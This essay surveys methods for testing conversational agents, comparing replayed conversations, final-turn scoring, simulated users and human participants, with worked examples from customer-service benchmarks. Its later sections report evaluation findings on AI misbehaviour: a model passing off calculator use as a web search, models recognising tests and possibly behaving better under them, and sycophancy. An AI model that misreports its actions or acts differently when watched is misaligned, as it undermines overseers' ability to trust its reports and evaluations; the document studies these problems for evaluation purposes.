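# Static and interactive evaluation of conversational agents: realism, reproducibility and cost

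## Three ways to test a conversational agent

A conversational agent is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language, by voice or in writing. Examples include Siri, Alexa, customer service chat programs for airlines and shops, algebra tutoring programs, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Most new ones run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers test an agent before they release it and again when they change it. Testing is awkward because the user's next message depends on what the agent has just said, and a different agent would have said something else.

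Testers need the user's side of a conversation to test an agent. They can take it from recorded conversations, have a program write it, or recruit people to write it.

Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020) define some of the usual terms in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems*. A *turn* is what one speaker says before the other speaks, and two consecutive turns make an exchange. The *history* is everything the speakers have said before a given reply.

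Evaluation is *static* when the user's messages, or the whole conversation history, are fixed before the test starts. It is *interactive* when the user's next message depends on the agent's last reply. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) express this dependence as a probability distribution P(*q* | *h*, *r*), where *q* is the user's next message, *h* is the history and *r* is the agent's reply.

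Static evaluation takes two main forms, which *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran side by side. In *final-turn scoring*, the agent receives a complete history, including replies that another agent wrote, and produces only the last reply. In *replay*, the agent writes all its own replies, but the user's messages come from an earlier conversation. Other papers use "replay" differently. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that choose which language model answers each message, uses "static replay" for a test in which the earlier replies are also recorded. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses "replay" for a session in which a program takes over a past user's goals and reacts freely to a new agent, which is a form of interactive evaluation.

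The program in that last case is a *simulated user*. Today it is usually a language model with a goal that the agent cannot see. A *participant* is a person who agrees to talk to the agent in a study. The *judge* is the person or program that scores the finished conversation.

### A customer returns a chair

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets customer-service tasks in an invented shop. One order in its database holds a water bottle at $47.84 and an office chair at $488.81. Suppose, changing the details a little, that the order has arrived and the customer, who paid by credit card and also has a gift card on her account, wants to return only the chair. The shop's rules require her to confirm the order, the items and where the refund will go, which can be the original payment method or an existing gift card. Each order allows one return or exchange, so an agent that returns the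 wrong item cannot try again.

Some months ago another agent handled this request, and the shop kept the recording. The customer wrote that she wanted to return something from her last order. The agent asked which item, and she said the office chair. The agent offered to refund her credit card and asked whether to go ahead. She wrote "Yes, that's fine", and the agent filed the return.

In final-turn scoring, the new agent reads the recorded conversation up to "Yes, that's fine" and only has to file the return. The old agent has already found out which item and which card. A new agent that would have started by sending back the whole order can still get full marks, because it never has to handle the earlier turns. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how feeding in the recorded history, regardless of what the agent would have said, hides the agent's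 earlier errors.

Replay does let the new agent begin. It asks which item and receives the recorded answer, the office chair. Then it asks whether the customer would like the money on her credit card or her gift card. The old agent never asked that, so the next recorded message, "Yes, that's fine", doesn't answer the question. The new agent can guess, or it can ask again, but then there are no recorded messages left and the chair isn't returned. An agent that simply proposed the credit card would have passed, so the test penalizes the new agent for asking a question that a shop might well want its agents to ask.

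A better recording would not remove the difficulty, since any recording contains answers only to the questions that came up in it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a past session does not specify what the user should say at every turn to an agent that behaves differently. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits an agent's past replies while keeping the user's messages, and acknowledges that its results hold only for those recorded messages and do not account for how users would have adapted.

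With a simulated user, a language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction from the tester. For example, the customer has bought a bottle and a chair, wants to return only the chair and get the refund on their gift card, and doesn't say much. When the agent asks about the refund, the model answers that the gift card would be best. If the instruction had left out the refund method, the model would have made up a preference, and perhaps a different one on the next run. Yao and colleagues had this problem with payment methods and rewrote their instructions until each task had only one correct ending.

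A participant can work from the same instruction, printed on a card. She might answer "gift card", ask which option is quicker, ask if she can return the bottle too, or lose patience and leave. Another participant given the same card will respond differently.

### Playing the user and judging the conversation

Each test involves two jobs, producing the user's messages and scoring the result, which discussions of "automatic evaluation" often fail to distinguish. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by using separate symbols for the simulated user, the agent and the rater. Deriu and colleagues note that people in a study may talk to the system, rate conversations, or do both, and they classify automatic methods by whether the methods imitate the user or the judge.

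The jobs can be combined freely. A participant can return the chair and then either rate the agent from 1 to 10 or leave the scoring to an *outcome check*. This is a rule that passes the agent if the database shows the chair, and only the chair, marked for return with the right refund. A language model can score conversations between people and agents, or play the customer while a second language model scores.

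Distinguishing between who talks to the agent and who rates it matters most when two methods disagree. If an agent scores 8 with participants who rate it themselves and 9 with a simulated user whose conversations a language model rates, the extra point may come from a simulated user who is easier to deal with or from a model that gives higher ratings. Dou and colleagues compared these two kinds of scores, so they first tested the rating step alone by having language models rate conversations that participants had already rated. Rule-based scoring needs testing too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their outcome check will pass an agent that files the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm it, even though the shop's policy requires confirmation.

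### How the methods arose

In early tests of spoken dialogue systems, the telephone and voice programs that preceded today's agents, people usually both talked to the system and judged it. Some researchers invited users to a laboratory, gave them a task to do under supervision, and then had them fill in a questionnaire. Others used real callers. For the Spoken Dialogue Challenge, which Deriu and colleagues cite from a 2011 report, the organisers diverted evening calls about Pittsburgh bus times to the competing systems and asked the callers for feedback. Crowdsourcing sites later replaced much of the laboratory work. Scoring systems on corpora, or collections of recorded conversations, required no callers at all. Researchers borrowed measures such as BLEU from machine translation, which count the word sequences that a system's reply shares with the recorded one. Li and colleagues explain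 in a 2021 review that these measures suit conversation badly because a message usually has many good answers and the corpus often holds only one.

Dialogue researchers began using simulated users in the late 1990s, though search-engine researchers had experimented with synthetic queries as early as 1973. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*, Balog and Zhai (2024) connect the practice with work by Young in 1999 and by Levin and colleagues in 2000, who described a conversation as a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. A system can learn to make such choices by trial and error, but it needs more practice conversations than people are willing to have, so simulated users supplied them. Researchers were slower to use simulated users for evaluation, which Balog and Zhai still called "much less studied" in 2024. The older simulated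 users often exchanged coded intentions with the system, such as "request: phone number", and so could not test how it handled actual sentences. *ChatChecker* (2025) traces the development from a well-known 2007 program of that kind to papers from 2023 in which language models write the user's messages.

### Two uses of a score

A shop may want to estimate how often its agent will succeed, for example to decide how many human staff to keep, or it may want to know which of two agents is better. A method can be accurate enough for the second purpose but not the first. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and agent B with 70%. Simulated users who are a little too helpful might raise both rates by 15 points, to 75% and 85%. The shop would correctly choose B but keep too few staff because it overestimated B's success rate. Balog and Zhai rely on this distinction when they say that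 a simulation need not be perfect for comparing systems, as long as it captures the relative differences.

That holds only if the error affects both agents about equally, and it may not. For example, a simulated customer might always say in her first message that she wants the refund on her gift card. If agent A never asks about refunds and agent B always does, this hides A's main fault and does nothing for B. A's score might rise to 75% while B's stays near 70%, and the shop would then buy the worse agent.

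For the first use, researchers can report a *calibration error*, the average gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people, over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Grouping the tasks keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. For example, an agent might succeed with people on 90% of easy tasks, 60% of medium tasks and 30% of hard tasks, and with simulated users on 80%, 60% and 40%. Both sets of rates average 60%, but the gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 6.7 points.

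### Rank correlation and its levels

For the second use, the natural measure is *ranking agreement*, how closely two methods agree on the order of the same agents. Researchers usually express it as a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with values near 0 when the orders have little relation to each other. Suppose participants rank four agents A, B, C, D and simulated users rank them A, C, B, D. Spearman's ρ, a common rank correlation, is calculated from the difference between each agent's two ranks. B and C each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of agents. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The two measures give different values for the same rankings, which is a reason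 not to compare a ρ from one paper with a τ from another.

A ranking can compare individual conversations or groups of conversations as well as agents. Dou and colleagues had nine agents tutor people in mathematics at three levels of difficulty. They could correlate the scores of 427 separate conversations, of 27 groups averaged by agent and level, or of the nine agents, each averaged across levels. For one simple simulated user, the three correlations were 0.27, 0.61 and 0.97. Luck and personal taste strongly affect the score of a single conversation, and averaging removes much of that effect.

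Averaging doesn't always help, though. When the task was writing a document, the same simulated user got 0.31, 0.55 and then only 0.22 at the level of agents. This is probably because participants had given seven of the nine agents average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so the "true" order of those seven depended on differences of a few hundredths of a point. Pearson's correlation, which takes account of how far apart the scores are, was 0.92 on the same nine agents. The simulated user could apparently tell the weak agents from the good ones but couldn't rank the good ones.

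Scores can also be grouped by task, ranking the agents within each task and averaging the resulting correlations, or by agent, ranking the tasks within each agent. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 automatic scoring methods for machine-written text by how well they agreed with people, using four groupings and three correlation formulas. On a set of news summaries, no two of the twelve combinations ranked the scoring methods identically, and changing the grouping changed the order more than changing the formula did. A claim that simulated users "correlate at 0.9 with people" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was ranked.

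### Realism, reproducibility and cost

*ReCoVR* (2026), a paper on finding videos through conversation, calls the tension between reproducibility and realism well known. Most arguments over testing methods are about those two qualities and cost.

*Realism* is how closely the user's behaviour in the test matches that of the people who will actually use the agent. It covers both the messages and how they respond to the agent. A real customer might say "Yes, that's fine", but hardly any would say it in answer to "credit card or gift card?". Human participants can also behave unrealistically, since someone working from a printed card has no chair in the hallway and no $488.81 at stake. Deriu and colleagues warn that controlled laboratory conditions may not resemble the world outside.

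*Reproducibility* means that another tester who repeats the procedure on the same agent gets the same result. Recorded messages keep the input identical, but an agent built on a language model may still reply differently from one run to the next, so its score can change. A simulated user can start from the same instruction on each run and still choose different words. Yao and colleagues allowed that variation on purpose and fixed only the outcome that counts as success. With human participants, neither the input nor the score repeats exactly, and a second study usually involves different people.

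*Cost* includes money, working hours and waiting time, and it matters whether a tester spends them once or again for every new agent. For its static test, *MultiTurnRoute* had nine language models answer every recorded turn in advance and had a judge rate each answer. Testing another program that chooses among those nine models then only requires looking up ratings. A study with participants has to spend people's time on new conversations for every new agent.

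## The case for fixed conversations

A static test takes more work to prepare than a goal for a simulated user, and its messages can't adapt to the agent. People who favour static tests accept these drawbacks mainly because every agent gets the same messages.

### Building a final-turn test

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that the tested agent has to answer. In one, a user asks for a Chicago restaurant for dinner with his girlfriend and mentions that she has a nut allergy. After the agent suggests some places, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. He doesn't mention the allergy again, and the agent fails if any recipe contains nuts. Other conversations test whether an agent still follows an instruction from the first message, edits the right version of a document,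 or stands by an earlier correct statement when the user contradicts it.

These fixed conversations began as live ones between language models. One model planned a conversation, and a second wrote the user's messages, which were meant to lead a third into a mistake. The researchers picked the third at random from six leading models of 2024. They discarded conversations that reached the turn limit without a mistake. People edited the rest and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. Editing took 74 minutes per conversation on average, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch.

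Sirdeshmukh and colleagues discarded the conversations that most of the six models handled well, so the scores are a poor measure of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six, passed 41% of the remaining conversations, and GPT-4o passed 13%. The researchers acknowledge that the test is biased against these six models. It is better suited to comparing models that were not used in the selection.

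### Scoring a reply when many replies are right

BLEU and other older metrics based on word overlap work badly for dessert recipes, because a reply to a user with a nut allergy could match the reference recipe almost word for word and still add almonds. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues ruled out scoring by fixed rules because most of their conversations have no single correct answer.

They also gave a language model the whole conversation, with general criteria for passing and failing, and asked it to judge the reply. It agreed with human raters only about 37% of the time. So they had the people who finished each conversation write a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the last reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%.

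The human raters passed only about 23% of the six models' replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The 94% agreement is clearly better than that. The judge without the question agreed only 37% of the time, so it must have passed more than half of the replies that people failed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that a model which can't handle these conversations itself can't reliably judge others on them. For example, a judge that overlooks the allergy would pass a reply that suggests the almond cake. The written question removes that difficulty because a person has already noticed the allergy. However, the researchers had to leave out conversations for which even the yes-or-no question was too hard for current judges, which limits the test.

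A written criterion of this kind is called a *rubric*, and it can have several items. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test for agents that people speak to, gives its judge the history and one rubric item. The judge assesses only the last reply and returns a short explanation and "true" or "false". In the example given with the instructions, a reply that suggests a cheese and mushroom pizza fails the item "Avoids dairy products in the recipes".

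Chen and colleagues leave even less to the judge. For each task, they list what the final reply must contain and what it must not. A language model only looks for evidence of these elements, and ordinary code then decides whether the agent passes. When they swapped one evidence-finding model for another, 92% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same. In the cases that people also checked, each model agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time. The criteria can also be wrong. Reviewers examined 100 of the tasks, which a language model had helped to write, and accepted the scoring criteria for 89.

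### Fixing only the user's side

Testers can write the user's side themselves instead of replaying messages from a past conversation. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Every model gets the same ten questions about a picture in the same order, including some that assume something false, and its own earlier answers remain in the history. This avoids much of the trouble with replay in the chair example, because a person can ask a list of questions about a picture without relying much on the agent's answers.

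A script can also fix when the agent learns each fact, which is called *scripted disclosure*. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a beginner wants an inventory tracker in Excel. Over several turns he asks for barcode scanning, a link to his payment system, live updates across several shops and demand forecasts. Finally he asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months, and a good agent should tell him that this has become a large software project that can't be finished in that time. In the scripted version, fixed templates deliver each new requirement at a set turn, with no language model playing the user. This ensures that every agent has all the facts before the last question, whereas a simulated user might leave one out or state it vaguely. Chen and colleagues note that scripting also makes the requirements easier for the agent to track.

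### Reusing real conversations

Companies with many users can build static tests from what those users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, after removing identifying information. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checks that reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers test the forecast by running the same checks on the new model's real conversations.

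In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which could mean predicting 15 bad replies in 100,000 when the true number was 10. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. In 13 cases where the frequency of some disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the new method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

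The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall, partly because many of the rates had barely moved. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix, and a smaller part to the use of old conversations.

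Another advantage of real messages is that models don't easily recognise them as a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of real conversations with a regenerated last reply, and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each traditional test they tried.

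Outsiders can't see OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with the last reply. Eleven of the models had scores on Petri, an interactive test in which a language model plays out worrying scenarios with the tested model over many turns. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

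That is a surprisingly good result for a static test, given that two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect common failings such as making things up, so the short conversations may not reveal the serious faults Petri was designed to find. They also found WildChat much less useful for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, where forecasting errors were about 37 times larger than for other failures.

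### The argument from identical input

Defenders of fixed conversations argue that if two agents read the same history, in which a user mentions a nut allergy, and only one puts almonds in the dessert, the user can't be the cause of the difference. A live user might have mentioned the allergy twice to one agent and once to the other. *MultiTurnRoute* gives this as the first reason for showing every model the same history, so that "quality differences reflect model capability alone". Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, built an interactive test because they think scripts miss how earlier replies shape a conversation, but they grant that scripts allow a controlled and consistent comparison. Giving both agents the same items also removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

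A fixed history also makes failures easier to locate. When a live twelve-turn conversation ends badly, the decisive mistake may have come at turn three, and the developer has to read back to find it. When only the final turn is scored, the developer has one reply to examine. The developer can then change the agent and rerun the same item to see whether the change helped, without finding another user. An expert can also write a criterion for that specific point in the conversation. A pharmacist, for instance, could specify which drug interaction the reply has to mention.

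Fixed conversations also require fewer new replies when a model is added. *MultiTurnRoute* tests programs that choose a model for each message, so in principle every sequence of choices produces a different conversation. Five models and five turns give 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. If every model instead answers each recorded message in its original context, 25 replies are enough, and a sixth model adds only five.

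Many questions developers ask are about a single reply. Anthropic, for example, tests its Claude models on individual messages about suicide and self-harm, including requests for methods from people in crisis. A reply that gives instructions is wrong however the conversation would have continued. In tests from around November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly risky messages and the older Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. But on longer conversations the figures were 86% and 56%, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

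Some messages depend less than others on the earlier conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* compared scores with and without it. Removing it lowered the score by at least 3 points on a 1-to-10 scale for 59% of the WildChat messages. The loss was smaller for the other 41%, and for those it probably makes little difference which agent wrote the earlier replies.

Identical input is harder to arrange for agents that use tools. An agent that looks up an order needs the shop's database as it stood on the day of the recording, and running an untested agent on the live database could do damage. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with programming agents and had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code from that date and other aids. A judge comparing real and imitated sessions mistook the imitated session for the real one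 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%.

### What the defenders concede

Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation". If *Y* is the old model and *X* the new one, the test measures *r*(*X* → *Y*), the rate at which *X* misbehaves when it answers histories from *Y*'s conversations. The company wants to know *r*(*X*), the rate in *X*'s own conversations. The two can differ if *X* leads users into different situations. For example, a model that calms angry customers early on will rarely face the furious messages that appear late in its predecessor's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried generating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. However, they were counting bad replies, so the result may not carry over to tests of whether an agent completes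 a long task.

Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, some of them badly. The users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic also concedes that this test measures whether a model can recover from a poor start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

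Fixed and interactive tests gave very different results when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. When given older conversations to continue, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's interactive test, where it wrote all its own replies, Opus 4.5 did very well. Both results can be correct, because a model may seldom start flattering a user but still go along with flattery already in the conversation.

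## The case for simulated users

If the agent being tested asks a question that the recorded agent never asked, such as whether a customer wants her refund on a gift card, the recording contains no answer. A simulated user can answer it, and testers can run thousands of simulated users without a person typing the replies. The test's value depends on how the tester builds the simulated user. The main designs differ in how much of the user's behaviour the tester decides in advance and how much a program generates during the conversation.

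### A goal and a stack of things to say

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that simulates a tourist, used to train a spoken system that helps tourists find bars, hotels and restaurants. The researchers needed the simulator because training took about 10,000 conversations, and they couldn't record any with a system that didn't exist yet.

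The program has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack, a list whose top item is always used next. At the start it holds one item for each constraint the user has to state, then one for each fact to ask for, with "goodbye" at the bottom. On every turn the program takes the top *n* items and turns them into the user's message. It draws *n* at random, and the number is usually small. A larger *n* simulates a more forthcoming user.

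In Schatzmann and colleagues' example, the user asks for a bar serving beer. The system misunderstands, replies that it will look for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program puts the answer "cheap" on the stack and a correction above it. This time *n* is 1, so the user says only "No, beer please!" and answers the price question in the next turn. When the system later names a bar and its street, the program deletes the requests for the name and address, which leaves the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

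This design keeps the user consistent, so the user can't forget the phone number or start looking for a hotel. How much the user says at once is random, and so is how the goal changes during the conversation, for example when the system asks about something the goal left out, such as price. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) therefore classes the method as a probabilistic framework and disputes the common description of it as rule-based.

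The stack contains coded intentions, so another component has to turn them into sentences. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian et al., 2019) compared several ways of doing this for restaurant searches. An agenda-based user that filled in sentence templates had a vocabulary of 180 words. When it reused sentences from recorded conversations instead, its vocabulary grew to 383 words and people found its language more varied, but they rated it lower overall, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.50. Shi and colleagues also found the rules laborious to write, even for this simple task.

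Schatzmann and colleagues trained their system on 60,000 simulated conversations and then tested it with 40 people. The system found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, although the speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. Training only on simulated users was evidently enough for the system to serve real ones. We can't tell from the experiment whether results with simulated users would have predicted that 91% success rate, because the training results were given in points for success and speed rather than as a success rate.

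### Agents that talk to themselves

Casual chat has no set task, such as finding a bar, so there was no obvious goal to give a simulated user. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) tried a cheaper partner, the agent itself. They wanted a live test because static tests had missed a common fault, repetition. One agent answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own, but in a live conversation it kept saying "i'm sorry".

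"Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems" fed each agent's replies back to it as if a user had written them, for 100 conversations of ten turns. A formula scored the conversations on features such as positive emotion, how closely each message followed from the last, and whether the agent asked questions. For each agent, the formula's weights were based only on people's ratings of the other agents. The scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with people's ratings.

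In this method, known as *self-play*, the agent talks to only one kind of partner. In *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022) had 11 chat agents talk to the same 24 other programs. The partner made a difference. One agent talked sensibly about its job as a sales manager when its partner was good, but with a weak partner it changed its department to marketing and its company's location from the Midwest to Los Angeles.

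The rank correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.85 for the fixed partners and 0.77 for self-play. Having the 11 agents talk to each other also gave 0.85, but a developer can improve an agent's score under that method by choosing which other agents to include. I think the difference between 0.77 and 0.85 is weak evidence that self-play is worse, since a few changes in rank among 11 agents would account for it.

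Sato and colleagues also chose their scoring formula after seeing which version agreed best with the same human ratings, which probably makes all three figures look better than they should.

### A language model with a hidden goal

Self-play would not work for the customer with the chair, because an agent talking to itself has the same information on both sides. She knows what she wants to return, and the agent has to find out. Agenda-based users already had a goal that is, in the words of *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), "unknown to the dialogue manager". An agent that could see the goal would have no reason to ask questions, and the test could not distinguish an agent that checks what the customer wants from one that guesses correctly.

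The simulated user must also lack some information. In τ-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer sees neither the shop's rules nor the agent's database searches. A customer who knew the rules could help a careless agent avoid mistakes.

In one of the shop tasks, GPT-4 plays a customer called Yusuf Rossi, and GPT-4o is the agent. GPT-4's instructions give Rossi's name, postcode and order number. He wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no lighting. He is "detail-oriented" and wants everything dealt with in one go. The answer key, which neither model sees, contains a single exchange covering both items.

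Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for his email address, which the instruction doesn't include, so GPT-4 improvises by having Rossi say he isn't comfortable sharing it in the chat and offer his name and postcode. The agent finds his account and asks which items he wants to exchange, and Rossi starts with the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock. The keyboard he wants is unavailable, but the agent finds one with no lighting for $269.16 and one with white lighting for $244.91. Rossi chooses the one with no lighting, as instructed, and confirms. The agent files the exchange, with a refund of $3.17.

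Rossi mentions the thermostat only then. The agent finds a suitable one for $249.01, gets his confirmation and tries to file a second exchange. The database returns an error because the first exchange changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent transfers Rossi to a human.

The outcome check computes *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the task requires, such as a price the customer asked for. Rossi's order has one exchanged item but the answer key has two, so *r* is 0.

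The agent deserved to fail, since the shop's rules required it to collect all the items before filing anything and Rossi had said he had a couple. But it was also unlucky that GPT-4, playing a man who wants everything done in one go, raised the items one at a time. The agent might well have passed if GPT-4 had named both at the start. Yao and colleagues answer that real customers don't know a shop's rules either, and that agents have to cope with all kinds of customers.

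The instruction thus fixes the facts, the preferences and the correct ending, while GPT-4 generates the wording, order and excuses, which can vary between runs. Yao and colleagues use this variation by running each task several times and reporting pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *c*. Six successes in eight runs give an estimate of 75% for *k* = 1 and 15/28, or 54%, for *k* = 2. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was below 25%.

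Newer tests still give the simulated user a hidden goal. *T1-Bench* (2026) does this for searches, bookings and cancellations across several kinds of service. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools. A caller to technical support, for example, might have to change a setting on their own phone.

### Deciding first and phrasing second

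GPT-4 had to track Rossi's wishes, decide what he would say next and write it, all in one step. Chen and colleagues split this work into three steps for TurnFlow. First, a language model reads the agent's reply and notes what the agent asked, what it got wrong and what information is still missing. Ordinary code then follows a fixed order of priorities to pick the user's next move, such as correcting the agent, supplying a fact or adding a requirement. Finally, a language model writes the message in the user's voice.

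In one scenario, the user wants a plan for the week's communications, including a call at 4:30 pm on a day when he leaves the office at 4:15. A good agent should notice the conflict. A language model playing the user with the whole scenario in its prompt let the conversation wind down without asking for the plan. A second version, with each turn's content assigned in advance, asked for the plan but never mentioned leaving at 4:15. The three-step user asked for the plan and mentioned when he was leaving.

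Chen and colleagues checked 40 scenarios by hand for errors of this kind. The prompted user completed 3 of them without spoiling the test, the user with preassigned content 14, and the three-step user 35. The difference is large, but it only concerns whether the agent faced the intended problem. A simulated user can deliver every fact on time and still not sound like a particular person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user follows controlled aims and doesn't cover the full range of noisy, emotional or inconsistent behaviour.

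*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stack of 2007. A language model adds, removes or changes items on the stack, or leaves it alone, and a separate call writes the user's message. The paper compares this simulated user with the ordinary prompted one on a corrected version of the τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. With a large Qwen3 model playing the customer, switching from the prompted user to the stack-based one raised the agent's success rate from 50% to 64% on the retail tasks but lowered it from 47% to 42% on the airline tasks. Interpreting a success rate from such a test therefore requires knowing which simulated user was used.

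### Adding knowledge and a writing style

Testers can also give the model more detail about the user it is simulating. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) builds each prompt from a goal, a profile and background knowledge. The profile includes details such as preferences and personality, and the knowledge comes from web pages, product catalogues and other material that a customer could have read. The model can draw on this information when the agent asks an unexpected question, though the customer described in the prompt may not resemble real customers.

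*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) reconstructs a real user instead of inventing one. It starts from a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent, and works out what the programmer wanted, what would have satisfied them and what prompted each request. If the programmer told the agent off for committing a change (saving it to the project's permanent history) too early, the simulated programmer complains only when the new agent does the same. A style profile records how long, formal and carefully punctuated the real messages were.

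The style profile mattered less than the timing. A language model rated how closely the simulated replies matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The full version scored 49.1, or 46.9 without the style profile. A model prompted with the same list of wishes, but no record of what triggered them, scored 25.6. In 78% of its sessions, it asked for something earlier than the real programmer had, compared with 33% for the full version.

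### What simulation makes possible

The strongest argument for simulated users is that the agent has to continue the conversation from the results of its own earlier choices. In the Rossi case, GPT-4o failed because of an action it had taken several turns earlier, which scoring only the final turn would have missed.

Simulation also makes large tests affordable. Chen and colleagues estimate that rerunning their original comparison of 12 models on 490 scenarios would cost about $300, or about five cents for each of the 5,880 conversations, not counting scenario writing and judging. The conversations don't depend on one another, so a developer can run them in parallel overnight.

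With simulated users, a tester can change one part of a test and hold the rest constant. Yao and colleagues removed the company's rules from the agent's instructions and ran the same tasks again. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks, apparently because common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it completed. A tester can just as easily keep the customer's goal and make the customer less patient. This is harder with human participants, who remember a task they have already done.

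With simulated users, nobody is hurt if an untested agent encourages suicide or recommends a dangerous dose. Simulation can also protect the company's systems. Lu and colleagues gave their simulated students imitation tools, which let them test awkward cases, such as moving an exam less than an hour before it starts, without changing a real booking.

Because of these advantages, developers may be tempted to rely on one simulated user for everything. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* warns that a system trained too closely on one simulated user may do badly with a different one or with people.

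### Are helpful models bad at playing users?

Most simulated users today are assistant models trained to be helpful, clear and thorough. Real users often write carelessly, leave things out and stop responding when they have what they need. Simulated users that are too cooperative will make agents look better than they are.

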